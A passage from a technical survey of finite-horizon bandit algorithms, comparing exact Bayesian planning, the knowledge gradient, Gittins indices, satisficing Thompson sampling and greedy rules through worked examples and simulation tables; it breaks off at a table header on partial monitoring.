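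Someone who knew which informant was reliable could consult it a few times and be confident of the answer, so the constant c is small and doesn't depend on N. Without that knowledge, finding the reliable informant can mean trying all N of them, with regret on the order of N. Long-run analysis leaves this regret out because ln T eventually exceeds any fixed N. With 1,000 informants, however, that happens only when T is above 10⁴³⁴. A decision-maker with any realistic horizon might do better to ignore the informants and use UCB on the ordinary actions, with worst-case regret on the order of √(AT).

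Wagenmaker and Foster measure the difficulty of learning a nearly optimal allocation with the allocation-estimation coefficient. This is roughly the number of exploratory rounds needed to distinguish the current best guess from every model that would require a different allocation. In the example with informants, it is on the order of N when N is large. Their algorithm, AE², follows the best allocation for the current guess in some rounds and tests whether that allocation is the right one in the rest. Its regret is close to c ln T plus terms that depend mainly on the coefficient.

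This is a large improvement for reinforcement learning with a finite number of states. Earlier methods were guaranteed to perform optimally only after a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states. The additional terms in the bound for AE² grow only polynomially with the number of states.

The same paper also proves that, unless ln T is at least roughly as large as a version of the coefficient, no algorithm can both find a nearly optimal allocation and keep its regret within twice the Graves–Lai value on every model in the class. T must therefore be exponentially large in that coefficient to achieve both. This limit applies to learning the full allocation, so it doesn't rule out using an action already known to provide information with little regret, such as the hint or the cheating code.

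## The case for planning against the time that remains

The Graves–Lai programme describes the best strategy for an extremely long run, and information-directed sampling (IDS) doesn't take the length of the run into account. But the allergy patient's blood test was worth taking with a year left and a pure loss with one month left. A decision-maker can account for the time left by planning, which means valuing each action by everything it could lead to in the remaining rounds.

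In the last round, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward, because there are no later choices for information to improve. With more rounds left, the same information can improve more choices. Suppose that in the hint example someone identifies the paying box, without using a round, when m rounds remain. The decision-maker then earns m. Without that information, opening new boxes until one pays earns m(m + 1)/200 on average, for m up to 100. The information is therefore worth 0.99 with one round left, 9.45 with ten and 49.5 with a hundred. It is never worth more than 49.5, because in a longer run the search would find the box anyway.

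In any problem of this kind, the value of learning the best action for free can't fall as the horizon grows. This value equals the expected regret of the best possible plan without that information. An extra round can't lower this regret, because the first m rounds of a plan for m + 1 rounds are also a plan for m rounds.

### Working backwards from the last round

The Bayes-optimal policy follows from a recursion over beliefs and rounds left. Let V(b, m) be the highest expected total reward with beliefs b and m rounds left, and let V(b, 0) be 0. Then

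V(b, m) = the maximum over actions a of { r(a, b) + Σ P(y | a, b) × V(b′, m − 1) },

where r(a, b) is the expected reward of action a, the sum runs over its possible outcomes y, and b′ is the posterior after outcome y. The first term is the reward in this round. The second contains the whole value of information, including what an action reveals about other actions, because V(b′, m − 1) is higher when b′ supports a better choice. A computer can solve the last round for every possible belief, use those values to solve the round before it, and continue back to the start.

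Exact planning is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. With two coins, a belief consists of four counts, the heads and tails of each. Over 1,000 rounds there are about 42 billion combinations. With ten coins there are about 5 × 10⁴¹, and in structured problems a few counts may not be enough to describe a belief. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* credits Richard Bellman with the exact solution in 1956 and calls it intractable in most cases. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem had already exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

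Jacko (2019) recounts Whittle's story in a survey, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, and argues that it is a myth that the problem is intractable for two coins. On an ordinary computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, Jacko's program solved the problem exactly for up to 4,440 rounds, or 1,440 if it had to store the whole plan. About 1,000 rounds took a few minutes, and about 4,000 took a few days. Most earlier papers had stopped at around 100 rounds. Jacko doesn't extend the claim to many actions, where the number of beliefs still grows too fast.

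Jacko also compared the exact plan with simpler rules for four pairs of coins whose chances of heads differed by 0.2. UCB1 and a version with a smaller bonus had five to ten times the regret of the exact plan. With the bonus tuned by trial and error, regret was still 20% to 100% higher than the exact plan's. These differences don't measure the value of knowing the horizon alone, because the exact plan also uses a prior and takes every future choice into account. For the coins with chances of 0.1 and 0.3, a rule that looks only one observation ahead had less regret than the exact plan. This can happen because the exact plan is the best on average over the prior, not for every pair of coins.

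### The hint, solved exactly

The hint example has many actions but simple beliefs, because only the number of unopened boxes matters until the decision-maker finds the paying box. Buying the hint in the first of T rounds loses 5 in that round and earns 1 in each of the other T − 1 rounds, for a total of T − 6. Opening boxes without the hint earns an average total of T(T + 1)/200 for T up to 100, and T − 49.5 for larger T.

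| Rounds | Buy the hint at once | Open boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 94 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 994 | 950.5 |

Buying the hint immediately is therefore worthwhile when T is at least 7. Opening one box first and buying the hint only if that box is empty earns T − 6.93, which is 0.93 less than buying immediately. Waiting longer is even worse until almost all the boxes are open, and by then it is better not to buy the hint at all. So the Bayes-optimal policy buys the hint in the first round if there are at least seven rounds, and otherwise never buys it. IDS buys it in the first round with a fixed probability of 17%, which is not optimal in either case.

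The threshold also depends on how much the decision-maker already knows. It is still seven rounds with 50 unopened boxes, but it rises to eight with 20 and to ten with 14, the fewest that can justify the hint.

### Looking one observation ahead

The knowledge gradient is a rule that keeps the horizon in the calculation but avoids most of the recursion. It treats the next observation as the last chance to learn. Let μ(a) be the current expected reward of action a, and let V be the highest such value over all actions. If the decision-maker plays a now and then keeps to whichever action looks best after the outcome, the expected total over m rounds is

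μ(a) + (m − 1) × E[V after playing a].

Subtracting (m − 1)V, which is the same for every action, leaves

μ(a) + (m − 1) × v(a), where v(a) = E[V after playing a] − V.

The rule plays the action with the highest score. According to *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016), it originated in problems where only the final choice counts, and later researchers adapted it to problems with rewards in every round.

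At the start of the hint example, V is 0.01. The hint raises V to 1, so v is 0.99 and the hint's score is −5 + 0.99(T − 1). Opening a box raises V to 1 with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves 99 boxes and a V of 1/99. The expected V after opening a box is 0.02, so v is 0.01 and the box's score is 0.01T. With six rounds, the hint scores −0.05 and a box scores 0.06, but with seven, the hint scores 0.94 and a box scores 0.07. The rule therefore chooses the hint when T is at least 7, as the Bayes-optimal policy does.

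The rule gets this right because there is nothing left to learn after the hint. It undervalues opening a box because it ignores the boxes that the decision-maker could open later, but at the start this error is too small to change the choice. With only ten unopened boxes and 1,000 rounds left, the error would matter. The knowledge gradient would buy the hint, for a regret of 6, although continuing the search would waste only 4.5 rounds on average.

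### When no single observation changes the choice

A more serious failure occurs when useful information has to build up over several observations. Russo and Van Roy give an example with two actions, each a coin flip that pays 1 for heads. The first coin is known to land heads half the time. The second lands heads with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the prior probability that it is 3/4 is p₀.

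Suppose p₀ is 0.2. A head from the second coin triples the odds that it is the better one, from 1:4 to 3:4. Its expected reward is then 0.46, still below 0.5. A tail lowers its expected reward. No single flip can change the choice, so v is zero for the second coin and the knowledge gradient picks the first. Flipping the first coin reveals nothing, so the same calculation applies in the next round and the rule picks the first coin again.

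This happens whenever p₀ is at most 1/4. If the second coin is the better one, the rule loses an average of 1/4 of a head per round, so its expected regret is (p₀/4)T. With p₀ = 0.2 and 1,000 rounds, that is 50 heads. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the horizon multiplies a value of zero.

A simple alternative does far better: flip the second coin until it has landed tails five more times than heads, then switch to the first for good. If the second coin is the worse one, this takes ten flips on average and loses 2.5. If it is the better one, the chance of ever switching away from it is 1 in 243, and the loss is then at most 250. Weighting the two cases by their prior probabilities gives an expected regret of about 2.2, compared with 50. By the exact recursion, the second coin is worth trying even with only ten rounds left.

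Ordinary coins with flat priors can have the same problem. In the earlier example, coin A had landed heads in three of four flips and coin B in one of two. Their posterior means are 0.67 and 0.5. One more head would raise B's only to 0.6, and one more tail would lower A's only to 0.57. So v is zero for both coins and the knowledge gradient flips A at any horizon, although B has a 29% chance of being the better coin. If A lands tails, a head from B could then put B ahead, so v for B becomes positive.

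Edwards and colleagues found that the knowledge gradient can also choose an action with both a lower expected reward and less left to learn about it than the alternative. One of their cases corresponds to two coins with flat priors, one of which has landed tails once and the other twice. The first coin has a higher posterior mean (1/3 against 1/4) and is more uncertain. But another tail would only bring it level with the second coin, so its v is zero. A head from the second coin would put that coin ahead, so its v is 1/60. With seven or more rounds left, the knowledge gradient chooses the second coin.

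Edwards and colleagues proposed variants that avoid these choices, and one variant did well over a range of simulated problems with independent actions. The original rule never makes this mistake when rewards are normally distributed. Even then, they found no advantage that would justify its extra computation when actions were correlated, although the rule should be good at valuing what one action reveals about others.

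The underlying cause is that information doesn't always have diminishing returns. With p₀ = 0.2, committing to one coin after a single flip of the second adds nothing to the expected reward per later round, but committing after two flips adds 0.016 and after four adds 0.027. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* examines this pattern in problems of finding the best of several alternatives with a limited number of tests. When many alternatives look identical, it is often better to ignore some than to spread the tests equally. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) gives the rule a performance guarantee for problems where returns do diminish, which excludes the choice between the known coin and the uncertain one.

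### Random draws or a count of the rounds

The same two coins show why IDS has to randomise. For any rule that depends only on current beliefs and makes no random draws, there is a prior under which regret grows in proportion to T. If the rule picks the known coin at some value of p₀ above zero, it learns nothing and picks that coin forever. If it picks the uncertain coin at every value of p₀ above zero, it never stops flipping it.

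The five-tails rule has this weakness, because the difference between heads and tails determines the posterior. No single cutoff is right for every horizon. The five-tails rule loses about 2.2 over 1,000 rounds but about 208 over a million, where waiting until tails are eleven ahead would lose about 4.7.

A stationary policy can avoid getting stuck if it keeps a small chance of flipping the uncertain coin. IDS flips it with probability p₀/(1 − 2p₀) when p₀ is below 1/3, which is one round in three at p₀ = 0.2. As evidence against the coin accumulates, this probability falls but doesn't reach zero.

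The Bayes-optimal policy needs no random draws, because it depends on the number of rounds left as well as on beliefs. At p₀ = 0.2, it flips the uncertain coin with ten rounds left and the known coin with nine. Randomising can't improve it, since the value of a random mix of actions is the average of their values, which never exceeds the highest one. Counting the rounds already played can also prevent a rule from getting stuck, as the ln t in UCB1's formula does.

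### Valuing several tests at once

Frazier and Powell proposed a fix called KG*. For each action, it considers playing the action 1, 2, 3 or more times in a row and then sticking with whatever looks best. It finds the plan with the highest expected total reward, plays that plan's first action once, and recalculates in the next round.

In the coin example with p₀ = 0.2, KG* tries the uncertain coin if at least 22 rounds are left. Two flips lose 0.3 on average compared with the known coin, and each of the 20 later rounds gains 0.016. The exact threshold is lower, at ten rounds, because a real decision-maker can give up after one tail, while every plan KG* compares fixes the number of flips in advance.

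Russo and Van Roy included both rules in their test with ten independent actions, binary rewards and 1,000 rounds.

| | Mean regret | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 0.7 | 11.9 | 159.0 | 204.2 |
| KG* | 18.4 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 46.9 | 76.6 |
| IDS | 18.0 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 35.6 | 51.9 |

The knowledge gradient has lower median regret than IDS because in many runs it settles early on a good action and doesn't spend time testing the rest. In the worst tenth of runs it settles on a poor action, and its regret is 159 or more. KG* removes most of this risk and has about the same mean regret as IDS. The pattern recurred with normally distributed rewards, where the knowledge gradient had the lowest median regret of all the methods, 25.9, but its regret exceeded 283 in 5% of runs.

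KG* takes more computation than the knowledge gradient. A direct implementation for 1,000 rounds needs on the order of a billion operations per decision. Russo and Van Roy used a shortcut that took 75 milliseconds with ten actions, compared with 0.04 milliseconds for the knowledge gradient.

KG* still considers only repetitions of one action, but some information can be gained only through a sequence of different actions. In the problem where one of 1,024 features matters and a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, outcomes contain no noise, so repeating a test reveals nothing new and KG* is the same as the knowledge gradient. Both rules assign zero information value to a test of half the features, because the result can't change the next choice.

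Both rules take the safe action every time when fewer than 1,024 rounds are left, and test the features one by one when there are more. Halving the candidates would beat the safe action with 19 or more rounds left. So although both rules use the horizon here, they still miss nearly half the available reward in a run of 1,000 rounds.

### The Gittins index

In one famous case with independent actions, the full planning problem splits into smaller problems. Suppose the decision-maker can play one uncertain action for as long as they like and can switch permanently to a fixed reward of λ per round at any time. The action's Gittins index is the value of λ at which starting with the action is just as good as taking the fixed reward from the beginning. The index exceeds the action's expected reward when there is something to learn and time to use it.

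For an untried coin with a flat prior, the index is 0.50 with one round left, 0.56 with two and 0.59 with three. If another coin is known to land heads with probability 0.58, the untried coin is the better choice with three rounds left but not with two. This is the problem of the known and uncertain coins, where playing by the index is Bayes-optimal for any horizon.

In the 1970s John Gittins showed that the index also solves problems with several uncertain actions if the actions are independent, the horizon is infinite, and each round's reward counts for a fixed fraction less than the previous round's. The decision-maker computes each action's index from that action's record alone and plays the action with the highest index, so a problem with ten coins splits into ten problems with one coin each.

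Under this discounting, the effective horizon never gets closer, so the policy doesn't depend on the round number and needs no random draws. It can abandon the better action forever, as in the coin example, but this isn't a mistake under the discounted objective. Losses in the distant future count for almost nothing, so at some point further testing isn't worth the immediate loss.

With a fixed last round, the index has to depend on both the posterior and the number of rounds left. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) defines such a finite-horizon index. In *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) points out that following this index isn't Bayes-optimal in general, because Gittins's theorem no longer applies, but also proves that it has a regret guarantee comparable to UCB's when rewards are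 normally distributed.

The index approaches the posterior mean as the run nears its end. One of Lattimore's bounds puts the difference at no more than 2.8 standard deviations with 1,000 rounds left, 1.5 with ten and zero with one. For an upper-confidence method with UCB1's bonus, the excess instead keeps growing and reaches 3.7 standard deviations in round 1,000, when exploring is no longer useful. In Lattimore's simulations, a fast approximation to the index did better than both UCB and Thompson sampling.

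The index also takes a lot of computation, and Jacko notes that with two coins it may be no easier to compute than the exact plan. It has an advantage when there are more actions, because the work grows in proportion to their number.

Information-only actions fall outside this theory. The theorem assumes that an action's prospects stay the same while the decision-maker plays something else, but the hint is useful because it changes what the decision-maker believes about all the boxes. An action's index depends only on its own future rewards. The hint always earns −5, so its index is −5 at every horizon. A box considered on its own has an index of m/(99 + m) with m rounds left, which is 0.91 for 1,000 rounds. A decision-maker following the index rule therefore opens boxes instead of taking the hint, as one using Thompson sampling does.

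### Planning a few steps ahead

When no index applies and the exact plan would take too much computation, a program can follow the recursion for a few steps and estimate the rest. The number of cases grows quickly with each step. With ten options and two possible outcomes per test, it is 20 for one test, 400 for two and about 10 trillion for ten.

*Robot Tool Design from Scratch via Behavior-Aware Hierarchical Optimization* (2026) illustrates both the gain from planning ahead and its limit. It uses the recursion to choose which partial designs to develop further with a limited number of trials. On its measure of search effort, where lower is better, planning two trials ahead scored 11,103 and planning one ahead scored more than 40,000. Under a different budget for calibrating the model, both scored more than 40,000. The program plans as if a trial of one partial design changes beliefs about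 that design only, so looking further ahead would not lead it to choose a trial for what it reveals about the others.

An approximate plan can still be useful. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) studies linear problems with rules about which actions are allowed within any window of consecutive rounds. Its method occasionally replans for all the remaining rounds. If each plan falls short of the best one by no more than a fixed amount, total regret grows at the same rate as with exact planning. But the method explores by optimism, as UCB does, and plans ahead to handle the constraints, so the theorem doesn't show that an approximate planner would recognise when an information-only action is worth taking.

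*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tests whether looking one step ahead is enough when searching over models whose training can pause and resume. The decision-maker must choose when further training is no longer worth its cost. The researchers preregistered the prediction that a stopping rule based on expected improvement would be nearly optimal. At low training costs, the rule stopped too early, and a planner that considered more models and more steps found value that the rule missed. At the two highest costs, the planner gained less than the cost of one more training step.

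These gains are averages under the planner's own statistical model. On real training records, they were smaller. On one of the three benchmarks, the planner achieved only a small fraction of the gain its model predicted. On the other two, the gains varied so much between tasks that in most cases they could not be established.

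## The case for exploring less when time is short

Planning backwards from the last round sometimes favours a test and sometimes rules it out. Several groups of researchers stress the second possibility, arguing that when Thompson sampling and upper-confidence methods go wrong over short horizons, they usually explore too much.

### A gambler who may have to leave

A gambler plays a row of slot machines while waiting for friends, and stops when they arrive. After each play, the friends arrive with probability 1 − γ, so the gambler gets L = 1/(1 − γ) plays on average. If L is smaller than the number of machines, there probably isn't time to try them all, and the gambler should expect to do better by trying a few and staying with the best of those than by searching for the best machine overall.

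The chance of still being there for the second play is γ, for the third γ², and so on. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards of the successive plays, the expected total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This is the discounted total from the Gittins index, so a discount factor can describe a random end as well as impatience.

Thompson sampling doesn't use γ. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) attributes this partly to the usual definition of regret, which doesn't properly account for time preference. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) analyzes an extreme case with an unlimited number of machines. Each machine pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and one play reveals it. Some untried machine is always better than the best one so far, so Thompson sampling never plays the same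 machine twice. It earns 1/2 per play on average, and its expected regret is L/2.

The gambler could instead keep the first machine that pays at least some cutoff c. At the best cutoff, keeping a machine that pays exactly c is worth the same as continuing to search. This gives c = √L/(√L + 1) and an expected regret of L/(√L + 1).

| Expected plays | Regret of Thompson sampling | Best cutoff | Regret with that cutoff |
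|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.82 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 99 |

The same thing happens with a limited number of machines. Suppose there are 250, and the best of the first 50 pays 0.98. Thompson sampling draws a value for each of the other 200, and there is a 98% chance that at least one draw exceeds 0.98. So it almost certainly tries a new machine. Doing so loses 0.48 on average in that round and can improve later rounds by at most 0.02 each.

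### Settling for good enough

Satisficing, a term that the economist Herbert Simon coined, means accepting an adequate option instead of searching for the best. In satisficing Thompson sampling, the decision-maker chooses a tolerance D, and the target is the first action whose average reward is within D of the best possible. The method plays each action with the posterior probability that it is this target. When there are very many independent actions, a round goes as follows:

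1. Draw a plausible average reward for every action tried so far.
2. Play the earliest-tried action whose draw is within D of the highest possible reward.
3. If there is none, try a new action.

With D = 0 this is ordinary Thompson sampling. With a larger D, the method tends to return to what it has already tried.

Russo and Van Roy bound the discounted regret by two terms. The first, D × L, is the loss from settling for less than the best. The second is the regret from finding the target, which grows with the square root of the information needed to identify it. In the slot-machine example with a tolerance of 0.05, identifying the target takes 5.7 bits no matter how many machines there are, while identifying the best of a million machines takes 20 bits.

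A small tolerance suits a long horizon because the decision-maker accepts a loss of up to D in every round. The method doesn't adjust D to the horizon automatically, so the user has to choose it. In one set of simulations, Russo and Van Roy set D to 3/√T for horizons from about 150 to 36,000 rounds, and regret grew roughly like √T, the best possible rate for that problem. They chose the 3 by hand, and their proof guarantees only a rate of about T^(2/3). Lu and colleagues found that too large a tolerance raises regret again.

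Satisficing also works when trying one action gives information about others. In another of Russo and Van Roy's simulations, a website had 50 rounds to choose among 400 advertisements. Each advertisement's value depended partly on two features it shared with others and partly on the advertisement itself. Satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per round, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A version that satisficed but ignored the shared features earned 0.79, so satisficing and using the shared features both raised earnings. But every advertisement had some chance of being the best, so the simulation contained no information-only action.

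In practice the target is often absolute, such as answering 99% of requests to a cloud service in time. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, point out that Russo and Van Roy's decision-maker must know how far the target lies below the best action's average reward. Their own method, SELECT, needs only the target. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while, then picks at random one of the actions the algorithm played. It tries this action a fixed number of times and then keeps playing it until the lowest average reward the action could plausibly have falls below the target, at which point it starts again.

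If some action exceeds the target, SELECT's expected total shortfall stays below a fixed limit, no matter how long the run is. A longer horizon therefore gives a decision-maker who cares only about the target little reason to explore more. But the limit rises as the target approaches the best action's reward, and Feng and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this.

### When many actions are nearly as good

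With enough actions, even the greedy rule can do well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems that last T rounds and have at least √T independent actions, whose average rewards are spread between 0 and 1. An upper-confidence method that tries every action once loses too much reward in these problems. With 5,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the first pass loses about 2,500 compared with always choosing the best action.

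They suggest picking about √T actions at random and ignoring the rest. With 100 actions, trying each one once loses about 50 in total reward. The best of the 100 has an average reward of about 0.99, so ignoring the other 4,900 loses roughly another 100 over the whole run.

In simulations by Bayati and colleagues, the greedy rule on a random subset of actions did better than UCB and Thompson sampling, even when those methods also used a subset. The greedy rule drops an action when its average falls below another's, so it discards poor actions quickly. It also drops some excellent actions after bad luck, but when there are many, at least one is likely to remain. For rewards of 1 or 0, they proved that greedy regret grows no faster than the larger of K and T/K, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate when K = √T, but with only two actions, greedy regret grows in proportion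 to T.

Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show how the greedy rule can fail with two actions that succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.1. If the better action fails on its first trial and the worse one succeeds, which has a 1% chance, the greedy rule never plays the better one again. It then loses an average of 0.8 successes per round. Averaged over all runs, the loss from this mistake is about 0.8 successes in 100 rounds and 80 in 10,000, so how much it matters depends on the horizon.

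They also studied choosing a setting on a continuous scale, such as a price. For up to about 12,000 rounds in one standard case, their guarantee for the greedy rule is better than that of MOSS, a method with the best possible growth rate. These guarantees are upper limits on regret, which can be far from the actual regret.

### Greed with a head start

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, keep the greedy rule but make it slower to give up on an action. For rewards of 1 or 0, their rule tries each action once and then plays the one with the highest score

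(S + α)/(N + β),

where S is the action's number of successes and N its number of plays. The decision-maker in effect credits every action with α successes in β imaginary trials.

Suppose the better of two coins lands tails on its first flip and the worse one lands heads. The pure greedy rule, with α = β = 0, scores them 0 and 1 and never flips the better coin again. With α = 4 and β = 5, the scores are 0.67 and 0.83. If the worse coin then lands heads half the time, its score soon falls below 0.67, and the rule flips the better coin again.

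Zhou and colleagues proved that a rule of this form eventually settles on one action for good. They divide its regret into the loss from being slow to drop worse actions and the loss from settling on a worse one. For two actions, let p be the better one's success probability, δ the difference between the two, v = p(1 − p), and h = α − pβ the size of the head start. Their approximate upper bound is then

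h + ½Tδ × e^(−2hδ/v).

The first term is the delay, which grows in proportion to the head start. The second is the loss from settling on the worse action, whose probability shrinks exponentially. The bound is lowest when

h = (v/2δ) × ln(Tδ²/v),

or when h = 0 if T is at most v/δ².

For coins that land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.5, v/δ² is 24, so the formula gives pure greed for up to 24 rounds. For 1,000 rounds, it gives a head start of 4.5, with a 1.2% chance of settling on the worse coin and a regret of at most about 5.7. For 100,000 rounds, the head start is 10, the chance of settling on the worse coin is 0.012%, and the regret is at most about 11.2. A higher chance of permanent error is acceptable in a short run because the error adds regret over fewer rounds.

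The formula is an approximation for large head starts, so it is least reliable when the recommended head start is zero. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows the two success probabilities, but not which coin has which. Because of this assumption, the bound can be lower than the 56 lost heads that Lai and Robbins's formula gives for 100,000 flips.

In practice, the decision-maker has to estimate the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues' program estimates each as (S + ½)/(N + 1) and recalculates α and β each time the most-played action's number of plays doubles. If the horizon is unknown, the program replaces T with the larger of 500 rounds per action and a number that grows slightly faster than the number of rounds played so far.

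They compared these rules with thirteen others, including optimistic Gittins indices, a faster approximation to the Gittins index. The table gives mean regret for their shortest runs, which had 600 rounds per action. The success probabilities were either spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99 or clustered around one third.

| | 2 actions, spread | 5 actions, spread | 2 actions, clustered | 5 actions, clustered |
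|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised greedy, known horizon | 4.11 | 17.2 | 7.21 | 32.3 |
| Regularised greedy, unknown horizon | 4.16 | 18.0 | 7.28 | 33.6 |
| IDS | 4.75 | 19.5 | 7.93 | 34.8 |
| Optimistic Gittins indices | 4.78 | 19.3 | 8.13 | 39.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 24.1 | 9.62 | 46.7 |
| Pure greedy | 42.5 | 132 | 43.1 | 197 |

With a known horizon, regularised greedy had between 25% and 32% less regret than Thompson sampling in these runs. This is good evidence that Thompson sampling explores more than it should when there are a few independent actions and about a thousand rounds. Regularised greedy also takes little computation, while IDS took more than 2,000 times as long in the first of these problems.

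The results don't support a purely greedy policy, whose regret was at least four times Thompson sampling's in every column. With only two to five actions, there aren't many nearly equal alternatives for it to settle on, and with 600 rounds per action, it can keep choosing the wrong one for a long time.

Across all the tests, regularised greedy with a known horizon had 13.5% less regret on average than its best competitor. This average somewhat overstates the advantage, because IDS didn't finish within the 24-hour limit in the longer clustered runs with five actions. The best remaining competitor was weaker, so the advantage there rose from 8% to over 20%. The version for unknown horizons also benefited from a somewhat lucky starting guess of 500 rounds per action, since the real number was always between 600 and 1,600.

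All the actions in these tests were independent, so there were no information-only actions to take. The rule cannot value one anyway because, like UCB1, it scores each action only from that action's own record.

### When pure greed is enough

A greedy rule can do better if it uses the problem's structure. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, studied a version that fits a model to all the data in each round and plays the best action in that model. For problems with a finite list of possible models, they found exactly when this works in the long run.

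The obstacle is a decoy, a false model whose best action is not truly the best but earns what the model predicts. Someone who plays that action sees no evidence against the model and has no reason to stop. In the earlier choice between a known coin and an uncertain one, if the uncertain coin really lands heads three times in four, the decoy is the model in which it lands heads one time in four. The known coin is the best choice in that model, and it lands heads half the time whether the model is true or false.

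Slivkins and colleagues proved that if there is a decoy, the greedy rule has some chance of playing the decoy's action forever after a single trial of each action, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T. Without a decoy, regret grows at most logarithmically. They also showed that almost all linear problems have decoys. But the chance of getting stuck can be very small, and over a short run it may add less expected regret than the exploration needed to remove it.

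The hint example has no decoy. An empty box gives a reward of 0, which proves that it isn't the best action, and the hint's reward of −5 proves the same about the hint. The greedy rule therefore succeeds by this standard. Like the Graves–Lai programme, the standard doesn't count the rounds wasted in the search, because their number doesn't grow with T.

### A short horizon with a hint for sale

Satisficing doesn't lead Thompson sampling to take the hint either. With any tolerance below 1, only the paying box is good enough, so satisficing Thompson sampling opens boxes one by one, as the ordinary version does. With a tolerance between 1 and 6, every box is good enough, so it stays with the first box it opens, even if it is empty.

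Suppose there are 100 boxes and only 20 rounds. Buying the hint first earns 14 on average, compared with 2.1 for opening new boxes until one pays and 0.2 for staying with one box. With a million boxes, the hint still earns 14, while searching earns about 0.0002. Adding boxes therefore makes searching by trial less worthwhile but the hint more valuable. The gambler's reasoning that there is no time to look for the best box assumes that the only way to find it is to try the boxes themselves.

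The same holds when the end is random. If the decision-maker expects L rounds, buying the hint at once earns L − 6 on average, while searching the 100 boxes earns about L²/100 when L is small. Buying is better once L exceeds about 6.4, which is close to the threshold of seven rounds for a fixed horizon.

The advice to explore less is sounder when good-enough actions are easy to find. Suppose the gambler with unlimited slot machines can also buy a hint that adds 6 to the regret and names a machine that pays 1. Over L expected plays, searching with the best cutoff has a regret of L/(√L + 1), which exceeds 6 only if L is above 47. With 20 expected plays, the gambler should ignore the hint and settle for a machine that pays at least 0.82. With the same 20 expected plays, someone facing the 100 boxes should buy the hint, because 99 of the boxes pay nothing and there is no second-best to settle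 for.

A method can aim for a modest target and still choose actions for the information they provide. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) describes a program that selects its own target by weighing the information needed to identify a target against the reward lost by settling for it. An earlier version played each action with the probability that it was the target, as satisficing Thompson sampling does, so it did not choose actions for their information. The new version applies information-directed sampling to the target, so an action can be chosen for what it reveals about a good-enough choice. The decision-maker sets how much reward the program will give up for an easier target, and has to judge what value suits the time available.

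## How often information-only actions matter

Researchers invented the hint, the revealing action and the cheating code to make Thompson sampling and upper-confidence methods fail, so these examples are weak evidence of how often such actions occur elsewhere. Better evidence comes from problems in which the decision-maker doesn't automatically see the reward of the chosen action. To learn the reward, someone has to inspect a product, label an email or ask a customer, which usually takes time or money.

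### Tasting apples and checking labels

Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, describe two standard problems of this kind. One is apple tasting, in which a packing plant either ships each apple or tastes and discards it. Shipping a rotten apple or discarding a good one incurs a loss of 1. Tasting reveals whether the apple was rotten, while shipping reveals nothing.

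Tasting may be the best action, because the plant does best to discard all the apples if more than half are rotten. Tasting is therefore not an information-only action, and Thompson sampling chooses it with the posterior probability that discarding is better. Both standard methods can handle this problem, which is much like the earlier choice between a known coin and an uncertain one.

In label-efficient prediction, the decision-maker guesses a label in each round and loses 1 for a wrong guess, but doesn't find out whether the guess was right. The decision-maker can instead look, which always loses 1 but reveals the label. Psychologists study a similar problem called the observe-or-bet task.

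Suppose one of two labels is correct 60% of the time, and each is equally likely to be that label. Always guessing the more common label loses 0.4 per round on average, while a look loses 1, so a look adds 0.6 to the regret and can never be the best action. Thompson sampling guesses at random every round and never learns which label is more common. An upper-confidence method never looks either, and both have an expected regret of 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Looking 100 times and then always guessing the label seen more often has an expected regret of about 103. The looks add 60, and a 2.2% chance of settling on the wrong label adds 43.

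This failure is worse than the one in the hint example, where Thompson sampling eventually finds the box with the reward. Here its regret grows in proportion to T because the actions it selects reveal nothing.

Information-directed sampling (IDS) does look. In the first round, a guess has an expected regret of 0.1 and gains no information, while a look has an expected regret of 0.6. By the earlier formula for mixing two actions, IDS looks with probability 0.1/(0.6 − 0.1), or 20%. Once the chance that it has the wrong label in mind falls to 1%, it looks about once in 300 rounds.

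### Four classes of problem

Both problems belong to partial monitoring, a framework that separates an action's payoff from the information it provides. One table gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and a second gives the signal the decision-maker sees. The decision-maker knows both tables but not how often each outcome occurs.

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted nearly all games with two outcomes into four classes by their worst-case regret. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) completed the classification for every game with finitely many actions and outcomes, even when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

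| Class | Worst-case regret, ignoring constants and logarithms | Example |
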